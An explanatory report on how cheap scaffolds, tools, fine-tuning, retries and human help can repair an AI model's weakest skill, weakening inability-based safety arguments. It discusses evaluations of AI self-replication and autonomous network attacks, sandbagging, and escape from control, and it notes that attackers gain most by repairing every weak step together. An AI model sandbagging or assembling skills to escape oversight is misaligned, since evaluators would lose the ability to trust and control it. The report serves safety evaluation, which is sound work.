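# Scaffolds, Tools and Fine-Tuning as Cheap Repairs to an AI Model's Weakest Capability

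## Why a missing skill is taken as a sign of safety

AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude are large neural networks that developers train, mostly on text, to produce text, code and commands. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. These models match experts at some hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. Some safety arguments rely on this unevenness. According to the weakest-link argument, if a catastrophe would take several skills and a model lacks one of them, the model cannot cause it, however good it is at the rest.

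After the main training, a developer, user or attacker can supply a missing skill by changing the model or the system around it. This report calls any such change a repair. If repairs take little money or effort, a missing skill offers much less protection than a test score suggests.

### Two tests with a hard step in them

Two results in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) show what a missing skill looks like in practice. The institute, a UK government body, had by then tested more than 30 advanced models.

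The institute uses RepliBench to measure self-replication, in which an AI system sets up working copies of itself on other computers without human help. The benchmark's simplified tasks cover four things the system would have to do: get hold of its own weights, obtain money or computing power, install itself on new machines, and keep running there without humans regaining control. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. The five top-scoring models did best at obtaining money and compute, and worse at installing copies and keeping them running. The institute judged that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

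The other result comes from a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to attack in stages. It had nine "flags", short snippets of text that a model finds by completing each stage. The institute published scores for the first three, each taken in isolation. Models were increasingly able to get the easiest flag, but success rates on the other two stayed low.

Anyone who took comfort from the cyber result did not have long to enjoy it. In the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts. The AI Security Institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for the same attack. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Testers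 at NIST, the US standards agency, later found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished the whole attack once in ten tries. (The December report left its nine-flag range unnamed, so the comparison may not be like for like.)

The next range, Zero Energy, was harder, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The conditions favoured the models. The testers had switched off the cyber safeguards, and according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its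 Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. A defended company would be harder to attack, but the claim that models stall after the first stage of an attack no longer holds.

The evidence on self-replication is less clear. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes tests at Anthropic. Small models, with 30 billion weights or fewer, could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, completed the whole chain, as did stronger models. The tests were simplified, with some security steps removed, as Reuters pointed out in *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's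 self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) argue that the work does not show self-replication, because the model in control ran somewhere else during the experiments. That is a good objection to the strongest reading of the results, but it offers less support to anyone who was counting on models to keep failing the later stages, because the 2025 evidence of that weakness also came from simplified tests.

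Most of this progress came with newer models, but some came with an update to an existing one: the updated Mythos Preview was the first to complete the second range. This shows that a measured gap can close quickly, but not how much work it would take to repair an old model.

### The argument in premises

Written out, the weakest-link argument is short:

1. The harm requires skills A, B, C, D and E.
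2. The system lacks E.
3. Therefore the system cannot cause the harm.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, from April 2025, is a serious attempt to supply both premises. It uses a version of fault tree analysis, an engineering method that starts from a failure and works backwards to everything that would have to happen first. It says that, under its breakdown of the problem, models that cannot do all the tasks "likely can't autonomously replicate". It does not claim that models that can do all the tasks can replicate. A model might pass every component test and still fail to replicate, since small chances of failure compound over a long chain of steps.

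The first premise is only as reliable as the list of routes to the harm that people have thought of. For example, models completely failed RepliBench's version of the identity checks that banks run on new customers, and the institute concluded that they would face significant barriers to using the financial system "without human enablers". That qualification is important because a model with a human accomplice would not need the skill to pass these checks.

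The second premise has a subtler problem, because "system" can mean two different things. Evaluators test a model in one particular set-up, but the system that might do harm is the same model plus whatever people add to it later, which can be quite a lot. A scaffold is software that runs a model in a loop, gives it memory and tools, and divides a task into steps. A tool is outside software that the model can call, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a specialised scientific program. Retrieval means finding relevant text and placing it in the model's input, so that the model can use facts it never learned. Fine-tuning, unlike these additions, changes the model's weights by training it further on a small set of examples or rewards, at a small fraction of the original training cost.

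Evaluators use the same techniques for elicitation, which is the effort to find out what a model can do at its best. If they put less effort into it than later users do, premise 2 can be true of the model they tested but false of the model in use.

### Inability arguments

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) puts this kind of reasoning into a form a regulator could check. A safety case, which six British industries already use, is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the setting its developer intends. The paper sorts these arguments into four families and illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber could not steal the diamond under any circumstances because the robber is an infant who cannot walk. In a control argument, the robber is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber could steal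 the diamond but would not. A deference argument relies on the word of a credible security manager.

An inability argument has to hold in any realistic setting, including one where the model runs on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. If it does, nobody needs to trust the model or its safeguards.

To make the argument, a red team (a group that plays the attacker) first lists strategies the model or its users could use to cause the harm. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins chosen so that a model failing them could not carry out the real strategies. One example in the paper is setting up an account on an online marketplace for paid work, as a proxy for surviving and making money on the internet. The developer then has to show that the model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them, for instance on human demonstrations of the tasks.

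Developers may train a model on a task they hope it cannot do, because failure without such training is weak evidence that it lacks the skill. The model may have needed a better prompt, or it may have been holding back. If it still fails after training on worked examples, the developer has much stronger evidence that it cannot do the task, at least by the methods in those examples. Clymer and colleagues call this approach the current gold standard for inability arguments, though they also say that researchers do not understand well when it works. Training can fail for ordinary reasons, such as too few examples, and a sufficiently advanced model might resist it on purpose.

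Two further conditions concern repairs. The model has to stay incapable for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or somebody modifies it. The red team also has to be competitive with the model's future users at finding ways to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team will probably not find the best scaffold for a given task. Their main answer is that a developer should show that the model is so far from the dangerous skill that advances in scaffolding are unlikely to close the gap. They give GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, as an example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they find it difficult to rule out that later modifications would make even GPT-2 dangerous.

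Companies have relied on this logic. Anthropic, for example, promised specific measures to secure its models' weights if its systems became able to survive and replicate on the internet, which implies that the measures could wait until then.

Clymer and colleagues judge that inability arguments can give strong confidence but scale poorly to more capable systems. They argue that a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably also have some dangerous skills, such as the ability to replicate itself at a profit.

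That last judgement conflicts with a hope that gives the weakest-link argument much of its appeal. Some developers want AI systems to do much of the work of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. If a model were excellent at research but lacked one skill it would need to escape human control, such as the ability to keep itself running on outside servers, developers could use it for alignment research without having solved alignment first. This plan depends on the model being weak at a skill that escape requires, and on that weakness lasting.

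### Jaggedness

Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a way to measure it. They compare a model with people, task by task, using the z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score, μ is the average human score and σ is the standard deviation of human scores, which measures how much people differ. A z of 1 means the model scored one standard deviation above the human average. To keep a few extremely high results from outweighing the rest, they cut off z-scores beyond a limit such as 3 in either direction.

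Their worked example uses the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. On the AIME, the human average was 6.24 points with a standard deviation of 3.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20. The model was therefore (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5, or 1.99, standard deviations above the human average, which they put at roughly the top 3% of expert performance. On the puzzles, people averaged 64.2% and the model got 41%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below the human average, or about the bottom 16%.

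The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of a model's own z-scores over N tasks, where z̄ is their mean:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

| Model | z, maths | z, visual reasoning | Mean z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

A J of zero means that a model is equally far above or below people at every task, so a uniformly terrible model and a uniformly brilliant one both count as smooth. The newer Gemini is better and, by this measure, smoother. These numbers are weak evidence, though, because with only two tasks J is half the distance between the two scores, and a third task could raise or lower it. Morris and colleagues offer the example only to illustrate the method. The visual reasoning column matters most for the weakest-link argument, because the score there rose from the bottom sixth of human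 performance to above average in a single model generation.

Morris and colleagues suggest that a highly jagged system may pose a lower risk of loss of control than a smooth one. It may lack the breadth to carry out complex plans across several domains, and so would still depend on people to fill the gaps in its abilities. They offer this as a hypothesis and ask for empirical work on it. They also warn that a system that is superhuman in one narrow domain but short on common sense could pursue a goal without anticipating the consequences. Unevenness protects people only from harms that require the weak skill. If a single superhuman skill, such as hacking, were enough to do the damage, a jagged model could acquire it while its average ability was still modest.

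The index compares a model with people when neither has tools, and they note that calculators, code generators and search engines could substantially change the performance of both. This caveat may matter more than any of the points above, because a gap in the model's profile may disappear once the model has tools, even without a person to fill it.

### Three causes of a low score

Premise 2 is that the system lacks a skill, but evaluators have only a low score, which can come about in three ways.

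The model may have the skill but deliberately underperform on the test, which researchers call sandbagging. When instructed to, models can fail at dangerous tasks while performing normally on harmless ones, and tests by the AI Security Institute confirmed that they can do this subtly. As of December 2025, the institute had no evidence of a model sandbagging unprompted.

The skill may be unelicited, meaning that the model has it but the testers did not set the model up to show it. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on six long hacking tasks, each of which it estimated would take a human expert more than eight hours. It capped the model at 2.5 million tokens (short chunks of text that a model reads or writes) per task. With the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six tasks on every attempt. When the testers removed the cap, which let the model work for longer but involved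 no retraining, it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

The skill may instead be absent, as it seems to have been when every model failed the identity check in RepliBench. Even so, the institute expected later models to score substantially higher, because image generation had advanced since it ran the test.

The difference affects how much work a repair takes. A better set-up can be enough to bring out an unelicited skill, and fine-tuning may expose a hidden one, but an absent skill has to come from a tool, retrieved text, another model, a person, or new training. Premise 2 is true on the day of the test only if the skill is absent, and even then it is true only of the model by itself.

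## How much one repair changes when success needs every step

Repairing one skill can leave a system's chance of causing harm almost unchanged or multiply it many times over, depending mostly on how the skills combine. The weakest-link argument relies on a strict rule that strength in one skill cannot make up for weakness in another. A missing skill is reassuring only under a rule like that, and the same rule determines how much somebody gains by supplying the skill.

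### Ways in which skills combine

Suppose a harmful task has n steps, and a system completes step i with probability pᵢ. Under the most literal version of the weakest-link idea, the system's overall performance equals the smallest pᵢ, so improving any other step changes nothing.

A more realistic rule for a sequence of steps is the product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If success at one step does not affect the chance of success at another, the chance of completing every step is the product of the chances for each step. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) made this kind of product famous in economics. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. In Kremer's model, a firm's output depends on the product of its workers' skills, where a worker's skill is the share of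 a good's value that remains, on average, after they do their task. The firm cannot make up for low skill by hiring more workers, so a restaurant cannot replace one skilled chef with two mediocre ones.

The chance of completing all the steps can never exceed the minimum, which is the chance of completing the hardest one. The two are equal only if the system completes all the other steps whenever it completes the hardest. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing them all is the product of their individual chances, which is lower.

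In an average, strengths offset weaknesses. Overall benchmark scores are usually averages, so a model can have a high score and still be unable to finish a task that needs every skill.

Economists have a formula that runs between these cases, called the constant-elasticity formula. With equal weights it is:

M = [(p₁ʳ + p₂ʳ + … + pₙʳ) / n]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. As σ grows, r approaches 1 and M approaches the average. As σ approaches zero, r falls towards minus infinity and M approaches the minimum. As σ approaches 1, M approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product. For a fixed number of steps, the geometric mean and the product rank systems in the same order.

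*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses this formula with σ below 1 to model the American economy. Under that assumption, the scarcest task, which the paper calls a weak link, keeps total output finite even if output on every other task is unlimited. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth in the model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075.

Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks forward, since damaging one link in a chain can do great harm. He gives the example of someone using a model that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab. The attacker may need only one weakness in the target, though every step of their own plan still has to work.

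### One weak step

Take a task with five steps. The numbers here are invented, but they resemble the profile that the weakest-link argument relies on. The system completes four steps with probability 0.9 and the fifth with probability 0.02. Its chance of completing the task is:

0.9⁴ × 0.02 = 0.6561 × 0.02 ≈ 0.013, or 1.3%

A repair that raises the weak step's success rate to 0.5 brings the total to 0.6561 × 0.5, or about 33%. That is a 25-fold rise, even though the repaired step still fails half the time. Making one of the strong steps perfect instead would raise the total from 1.31% to 1.46%, a 1.11-fold rise.

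The other rules give very different answers for the same system:

| Rule | Before | Weak step raised to 0.5 | Gain | Gain from perfecting a strong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.020 | 0.500 | 25-fold | none |
| Product | 0.013 | 0.328 | 25-fold | 1.11-fold |
| Constant elasticity, σ = 0.5 | 0.092 | 0.776 | 8.4-fold | 1.002-fold |
| Average | 0.724 | 0.820 | 1.13-fold | 1.03-fold |

Under averaging, the system already scores 0.72 with the weak step unrepaired, so nobody would have called it safe. The system looks nearly harmless under the minimum or the product, but the same repair then raises its score 25-fold. Anyone who considers the system safe because success needs every step also has to accept that repairing the weak step is very valuable.

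A little calculus gives the general result. Hold every other step fixed and change pᵢ slightly. The product then changes at the rate:

∂P/∂pᵢ = the product of all the other steps = P/pᵢ

Reliability engineers call this rate Birnbaum importance, after Zygmund William Birnbaum, who proposed it in 1969. Rausand's teaching slides, *Component Importance*, derive it for two components in series, and *TPK4120* (Vatn, 2021) gives the version for any number. P is the same for every step, so P/pᵢ is largest where pᵢ is smallest. In the example it is 0.656 for the weak step and 0.0146 for each strong one, so a small improvement to the weak step raises P about 45 times as much as the same improvement to a strong one.

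When success needs every step, the gain from improving one step by a given amount depends only on how reliable the other steps are. The better a model is at everything else, the more it gains from the one skill it lacks. Giving the same skill to a model that is poor at everything would achieve very little. Kremer found the same effect in the labour market, where firms with highly skilled workers in all the other jobs gain most from a highly skilled worker in the last one, and so bid the most for that worker.

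Birnbaum importance describes small changes, but most repairs are large. For those, Rausand gives improvement potential, the amount the whole system would gain if one component became perfect. It is 64 percentage points for the weak step and 0.15 points for a strong one. Doubling any step's success rate doubles the product, but a step at 0.9 cannot double, while a step at 0.02 could improve fifty-fold.

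All of this assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, and Rausand warns that Birnbaum's definition in this form does not work when components share a cause of failure. AI models may often violate this assumption. A model that misunderstands a computer network at the start may make related mistakes at several later steps, and a repair that helps it notice mistakes may improve several steps at once. The 25-fold figure is for a repair that changes only the weak step of the five.

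### Two weak steps

Now suppose two steps each have a 0.02 probability of success and the other three each have 0.9. The chance that all five succeed is 0.9³ × 0.02², or 0.03%. Raising one of the weak steps to 0.5 brings it to 0.7%, and raising both to 0.5 brings it to 18%.

Each repair multiplies the chance of success by 25, but the first adds about 0.7 percentage points and the second about 17.5. An evaluator who tried the repairs one at a time, removing each before trying the next, would get 0.7% both times and could reasonably conclude that neither made much difference. A second missing skill therefore gives real protection against a single repair, but only until somebody makes both.

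After each repair, the next weakest step becomes the main limit. In the system with one weak step, even a perfect repair leaves the chance of success at 66%, because four steps at 0.9 remain. After that, only improvements to those four can help, and improving any one of them multiplies the chance of success by at most 1.11, so later repairs help much less than the first.

Research on automation helps explain why counting weak steps is only a rough guide. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) argues that tasks should not be considered one by one, because automating one changes the return to automating the others. In the paper's model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, so when a machine takes over one, the worker can spend that time on the rest. If the same holds for a person working with an AI model, repairing one of the AI model's steps could also improve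 the steps the person still does.

The other reason is the position of the weak steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds that the gains from automation depend on both how many steps AI can do and how those steps cluster in a workflow. This suggests that in a harmful task, two adjacent weak steps may give less protection than two far apart, because one tool or helper could take over both in a single handover.

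### Trying again

Sometimes the weak step needs no new skill at all, only more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.02 and k = 35, this gives 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51%. Thirty-five attempts therefore have the same effect as the repair in the example above, without changing the model. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, that the system can tell when it has succeeded, and that failed attempts have no consequences, though each of these assumptions can be false in practice.

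Assuming that attempts are independent is reasonable for a single task, but it can badly mislead when 2% is an average over many tasks. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated attempts by the Pythia family of language models at 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance of failing every time fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average over all the problems improved much more slowly because a few problems had tiny chances of success. For example, two sets of tasks can both average 2% if every task in the first has a 2% chance of success, while in the second one task in fifty always succeeds and the others never do. With thirty-five attempts per task, the average chance of at least one success rises to 51% in the first set but stays at 2% in the second.

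*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the formula gives an upper limit for a mixed set of tasks. The paper uses a correlation, ρ, to measure how much success rates differ between problems; ρ is zero when all problems are equally hard. Putting an average success rate of 2% and a ρ of 0.1 into one of its models cuts the chance of at least one success in 35 attempts from 51% to about 26%. Repeated attempts at the same problem showed almost no dependence on each other, so most of the shortfall comes from differences between problems. An evaluator estimating how much retrying could help with a particular step should therefore measure that step and not rely on a benchmark average.

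A correct attempt is also of little use if nobody can recognise it. Bay and Yearick point out that a system without an outside check has to pick one answer, often the most common, which on some problems is wrong. On those problems, more attempts make the system more likely to pick the wrong answer. This problem does not arise with proofs that a computer can verify, programs that have to pass tests, or much of hacking, where a password either opens an account or does not. Where a step gives no such feedback, 35 attempts may produce 35 candidates with no good way to choose among them.

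How much work a failure wastes depends on where the weak step comes in the sequence. Kremer considers production in stages, where workers can spot a defective item and stop working on it. His example is Rembrandt's studio, where one assistant prepared the canvas and another painted most of a figure before Rembrandt did the face and hands. A mistake at the end wastes more work than one at the beginning, so it is better to put the best workers last. The same is true of a system that has to start again after every failure. If the weak step in the five-step example comes first, the system needs about 81 step attempts on average for each complete success. If it comes last, the system needs about 312. A system that can save its progress and retry only the weak step needs an average of 50 attempts at that step. In a defended network, a failed attempt may alert the security team, and the system may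 not get another try.

Extra effort also does little for a step that the system will almost certainly fail. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studies AI agents that train other models further to improve them. Agents that used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens as the baseline made clear gains on easier mathematics and coding tests. On AIME 2025, the hardest test, about 14 million additional tokens led to one more solved problem, a difference that could be due to chance. When a task needed a strategy that the agent had not started with, the agent used the extra tokens to refine the strategy it already had.

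### The cheapest way through

A low score does not reveal how hard the weakness is to remove. A step at 2% may need only a better prompt, while a step at 40% may need a laboratory that nobody can get into. A more useful measure of the margin is the cost of the cheapest set of repairs that would make the system dangerous:

margin = the lowest cost(S) for which P(S) ≥ T

Here S is a set of repairs, P(S) is the chance of success after making them, and T is the chance of success that counts as dangerous. If T is 10%, the system with one weak step needs one repair, which raises its chance of success to 33%. The system with two weak steps needs both repaired, because one repair leaves its chance at 0.7%. Its margin is the combined price of the two repairs, unless a single repair covers both steps.

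The set S has to include ways of avoiding the weak step altogether. In reliability engineering, two components that can each do the same job form a parallel structure. If they succeed independently with probabilities p and q, Rausand gives the chance that at least one works as:

p + q − pq

Suppose the weak step's success rate stays at 0.02, but somebody finds a different route that works half the time. The chance of getting past that point becomes 0.02 + 0.5 − 0.01, or 0.51, and the chance of completing the whole task becomes 33%. This has the same effect as repairing the model, although the model has not improved. In a parallel structure the strongest component matters most, whereas in a chain the weakest does, so once a good route exists, the model's weakness at the original one hardly matters.

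Jones and Tonetti similarly model a fixed list of tasks, each of which can have many procedures, and producers use the cheapest. Farmers have always had to till the soil, but they have gone from doing it by hand to using an ox and plough, and now a GPS-guided tractor. The task remains essential, but being bad at one procedure stops mattering once a better one is available. A safety argument can be based on a correct claim that the system must do E and still rely on a test of only one procedure for E.

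*On Jaggedness* (2026), a short essay, applies the O-ring model to people working with AI. If it is cheap enough to split the work into separate tasks, each task can go to whichever of the two is better at it, and output becomes:

max(q₁ᴴ, q₁ᴬ) × max(q₂ᴴ, q₂ᴬ) × … × max(qₙᴴ, qₙᴬ)

The letters H and A stand for the human and the AI. A model's worst skill doesn't affect the result of this formula wherever a person is better at the same task. The essay concedes that some messy jobs are hard to split up, and that the gains may be much smaller when a person and a model can only swap large bundles of tasks. In the essay's words, judging AI by its worst performance is "a lagging indicator, closer to the opposite of caution", because by the time a very uneven model reaches human level at its weakest skill, it will be far past human level at most of the others.

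The cost of a repair can depend heavily on the route chosen. Suppose it would cost $2 million to train the missing skill into the model, $20,000 to build a tool that does the step half the time, and $5,000 to pay a person who does it equally well. The margin is $5,000, the price of the cheapest route. The $2 million figure measures only how far the model is from learning the skill itself.

### Measuring the gap in training compute

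Prices in money change quickly and vary from one buyer to another. A more stable unit comes from a survey of what the field calls post-training enhancements, which includes most of the repairs discussed here. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare improvements on tests that have nothing else in common. Ten more points in mathematics may mean much more, or much less, than ten more points on a knowledge quiz. They therefore asked how much extra training compute would have brought the same improvement, where compute means the number of calculations that training uses. They called the answer the compute-equivalent gain and defined it in four steps:

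1. Measure the performance p of a model that a developer has trained as efficiently as possible with compute C.
2. Add the repair and measure the new performance, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that training would need to reach p* without the repair.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ calculations scores 40% on a test, or 55% with a search tool. If a model without the tool would need 5 × 10²⁴ training calculations to score 55%, the tool has a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on that test.

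The gain measures how much a repair improves a model, not how much compute the repair takes. A repair can take far less compute than the extra training it replaces. Suppose a model would need ten times its original training compute to get past its weak step without a repair. A repair with a gain of at least 10 on that step would also get the model past it, and might take only 0.1% of the original training compute. The repair would then use 10,000 times less compute than the larger training run.

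Davidson and colleagues worked from published results rather than running experiments, usually by finding a small model that, with the enhancement, beat a larger one. Toolformer, for instance, is a model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. On tests of facts, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights that took about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20.

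In other cases the researchers had to estimate the relationship between compute and performance. One technique improved a verifier, a model that picks the best of several solutions to a mathematics problem, by having people mark each step of the reasoning and not only the final answer. This raised the score by about 8 percentage points, while a separate comparison suggested that 200 times more training compute raised it by 20. Assuming that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the researchers estimated that the technique was equivalent to 200^(8/20), or about 8, times more training compute. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption of linearity.

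### What the survey found

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a summary that the research group published under the same title, puts the typical gain at between 5 and 30 on relevant tests. Every enhancement had a one-time cost below 10% of the model's original training, and often below 0.1%. Most did not make the model more expensive to run, but some raised the running cost by up to about 100 times. The paper itself lists one that raised it 200 times. These are some of the individual estimates:

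| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | from none to over 20 | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | from about 2 to over 26 | 0 | 5–50 |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | about 9 on several tests | 0 | 10 |
| An agent that searches through possible actions (LATS) | over 10 in coding | 0 | about 80 |
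| A verifier choosing among 100 solutions | over 26 in mathematics | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | from about 5 to over 67 | about 10% | 1 |

Davidson and colleagues estimate that the compute for training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, cost about $50 million. A one-time cost of 0.1% of that is $50,000, which a small company and many individuals could afford. An enhancement's high running cost is less of an obstacle to misuse than it may seem, because someone who needs a single success pays it only once.

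These figures leave out labour. The improved verifier used about 0.001% of the original training compute, but it also needed people to label 800,000 reasoning steps. At five seconds a label, that is more than 1,100 hours of work.

The gains also vary widely between tasks. Toolformer showed no significant improvement in translation even though one of its tools was a translation system. Adding retrieval to existing models brought a gain of 43 on one set of texts and almost nothing on two others. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, has one of the largest figures in the survey, over 3,900, for how often people preferred its answers. But OpenAI had trained it on exactly that kind of preference, and it showed no gain on many standard language tests. We therefore can't infer much from a typical gain of 5 to 30 about whether a particular weak step has a cheap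 repair.

Davidson and colleagues give several reasons to distrust individual estimates. People who invent a technique tend to publish the tests on which it does best. Some of the larger models in the comparisons were trained too little for their size, which makes the enhancements look better than they are. For example, when Davidson and colleagues repeated their estimate for step-by-step reasoning with more recent models, the gains were smaller.

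The most serious problem here is that the measure stops making sense when extra training would not help. A bare language model cannot run code or browse the web, however large it is, so no amount of training compute can match what an agent gains from doing so. A high number may therefore mean that the repair is very good, or only that training is a poor way to get the skill. For a skill that is entirely absent, there may be no number at all, which leaves only the cost of the repair to report.

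### After the survey

Policymakers adopted the survey's main finding. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes 16 enhancement methods that generally use less than 1% of the original training compute and improve a model about as much as five times more training would. That figure is slightly lower than the survey's results, most of which were above five. The report also reduces widely varying gains to a single number, which later research has made harder to defend.

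A gain measured on a small model may be too high or too low for a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which is about better ways of training models and not about repairs, replaces the fixed multiplier with a function f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new one needs only C/f(C), and f can change as C grows. Davidson and colleagues had already warned that gains can vary with scale, and thought larger models often benefit more from enhancements.

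The type of skill also matters. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares models that have had only their main training with the best results developers had achieved by further training models that used the same compute in main training. The models without further training were already close to the best results on tests of knowledge such as MMLU-Pro, but far below them on hard mathematics and following instructions. On this evidence, further training adds much more for reasoning and following instructions than for knowing facts. Missing facts may still be easy to supply in another way, such as by letting the model look them up.

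The underlying model still matters after a good repair. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), small models were trained on records of human games and then fine-tuned on puzzles. Among models of the same size, those with more of the original training always did better after fine-tuning. The largest training runs used only 6.5 × 10¹⁹ calculations, a few thousand times fewer than GPT-3, so the result may not carry over to frontier models. If it does, a strong model will do better than a weak one after the same fine-tuning, and a developer cannot assume that last year's test of a repair applies to this year's model.

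### Why the gains do not multiply

Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined gain from several repairs on any one task is much lower than the product of their separate gains, though few studies report both. If the gains did multiply, sixteen repairs with a gain of 5 each would be equivalent to about 150 billion times more training compute, which is absurd.

The simplest reason is that repairs overlap. If a model makes arithmetic mistakes, a calculator will fix most of them. So will a verifier that rejects wrong answers, but whichever is added second can fix only what the first missed. The gains can also be uneven, as they were for AlphaCode, a system that writes programs for coding competitions. Its developers added six enhancements, one after another, to a version with about a billion weights. The share of problems it solved went from 6.7% to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and 12.2%.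 Three of the six additions made the score slightly worse, but together the six nearly doubled it. A model with about 300 million weights and all six enhancements solved more than the larger model did with none.

Another reason is that the gains are often on different tasks. A 20-fold gain in arithmetic and a 13-fold gain in question answering do not combine into a 260-fold gain on any task.

In the example with two weak steps, two 25-fold improvements made a 625-fold one because they acted on different steps, and chances of success multiply along a chain of independent steps. Two repairs to the same step, by contrast, would fix some of the same failures, and that step's probability of success can never exceed 1. Someone planning an attack would therefore do better to spread repairs over all the weak steps than to concentrate them on one, and an evaluator who wants to find the margin should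 try the same combinations.

This makes future gains hard to forecast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training enhancements make models about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, the same weights would perform two years later as if the developer had used nine times the compute. But the figure is an average over many uses, while a safety argument may depend on one weak skill that improves much faster or not at all. The record is also short, since nearly all the enhancements in the survey date from 2022 and 2023. Davidson and colleagues expected some techniques, such as majority voting among many answers, to give one-time gains, and others, such as tools and agents, to keep improving. That was one of their reasons for recommending a safety buffer.

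SaferAI, an organisation that works on risk assessment, tried to make a forecast from the survey but called its estimates very rough. It mainly concluded that the existing data were insufficient. It wanted researchers to run experiments on how well different enhancements combine, and to measure their effect directly on tests of dangerous capabilities instead of inferring it from average gains on ordinary tasks.

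## Agent scaffolds that supply planning, memory and error checking

A language model on its own only turns one piece of text into another. It keeps no record of earlier exchanges, cannot run a command, and cannot find out whether its answer worked. A scaffold, which many researchers call a harness, adds these abilities without changing the model's weights, so anyone who can send text to a model can build one.

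Scaffolds can be large. *HARBOR* (2026), a paper on tuning them automatically, cites an audit of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that attributes about 98.4% of the code to the scaffold and 1.6% to the AI's decision logic. These figures give some idea of how much engineering now goes into the software around a model, but they don't show whether the scaffold matters more than the model, because the model's weights are not part of the code.

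### The agent loop

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a program. A typical scaffold repeats six steps:

1. It assembles the input, which includes the task, some instructions, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. It sends this text to the model, which replies with some reasoning and a proposed action, such as a command that runs the program's tests.
3. It carries out the action, usually in a sandbox, which is a computer environment closed off from everything else.
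4. It captures the result, for example an error message.
5. It updates the memory by adding the action and result to the record. If the record has grown too long, it summarises or deletes the older parts.
6. It applies a stopping rule. The loop ends if the model declares the task finished, if the tests pass, or if the agent has used up its budget. Otherwise the scaffold goes back to the first step.

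The simplest common scaffold, ReAct, does little more than this. More elaborate ones add parts that compensate for particular weaknesses.

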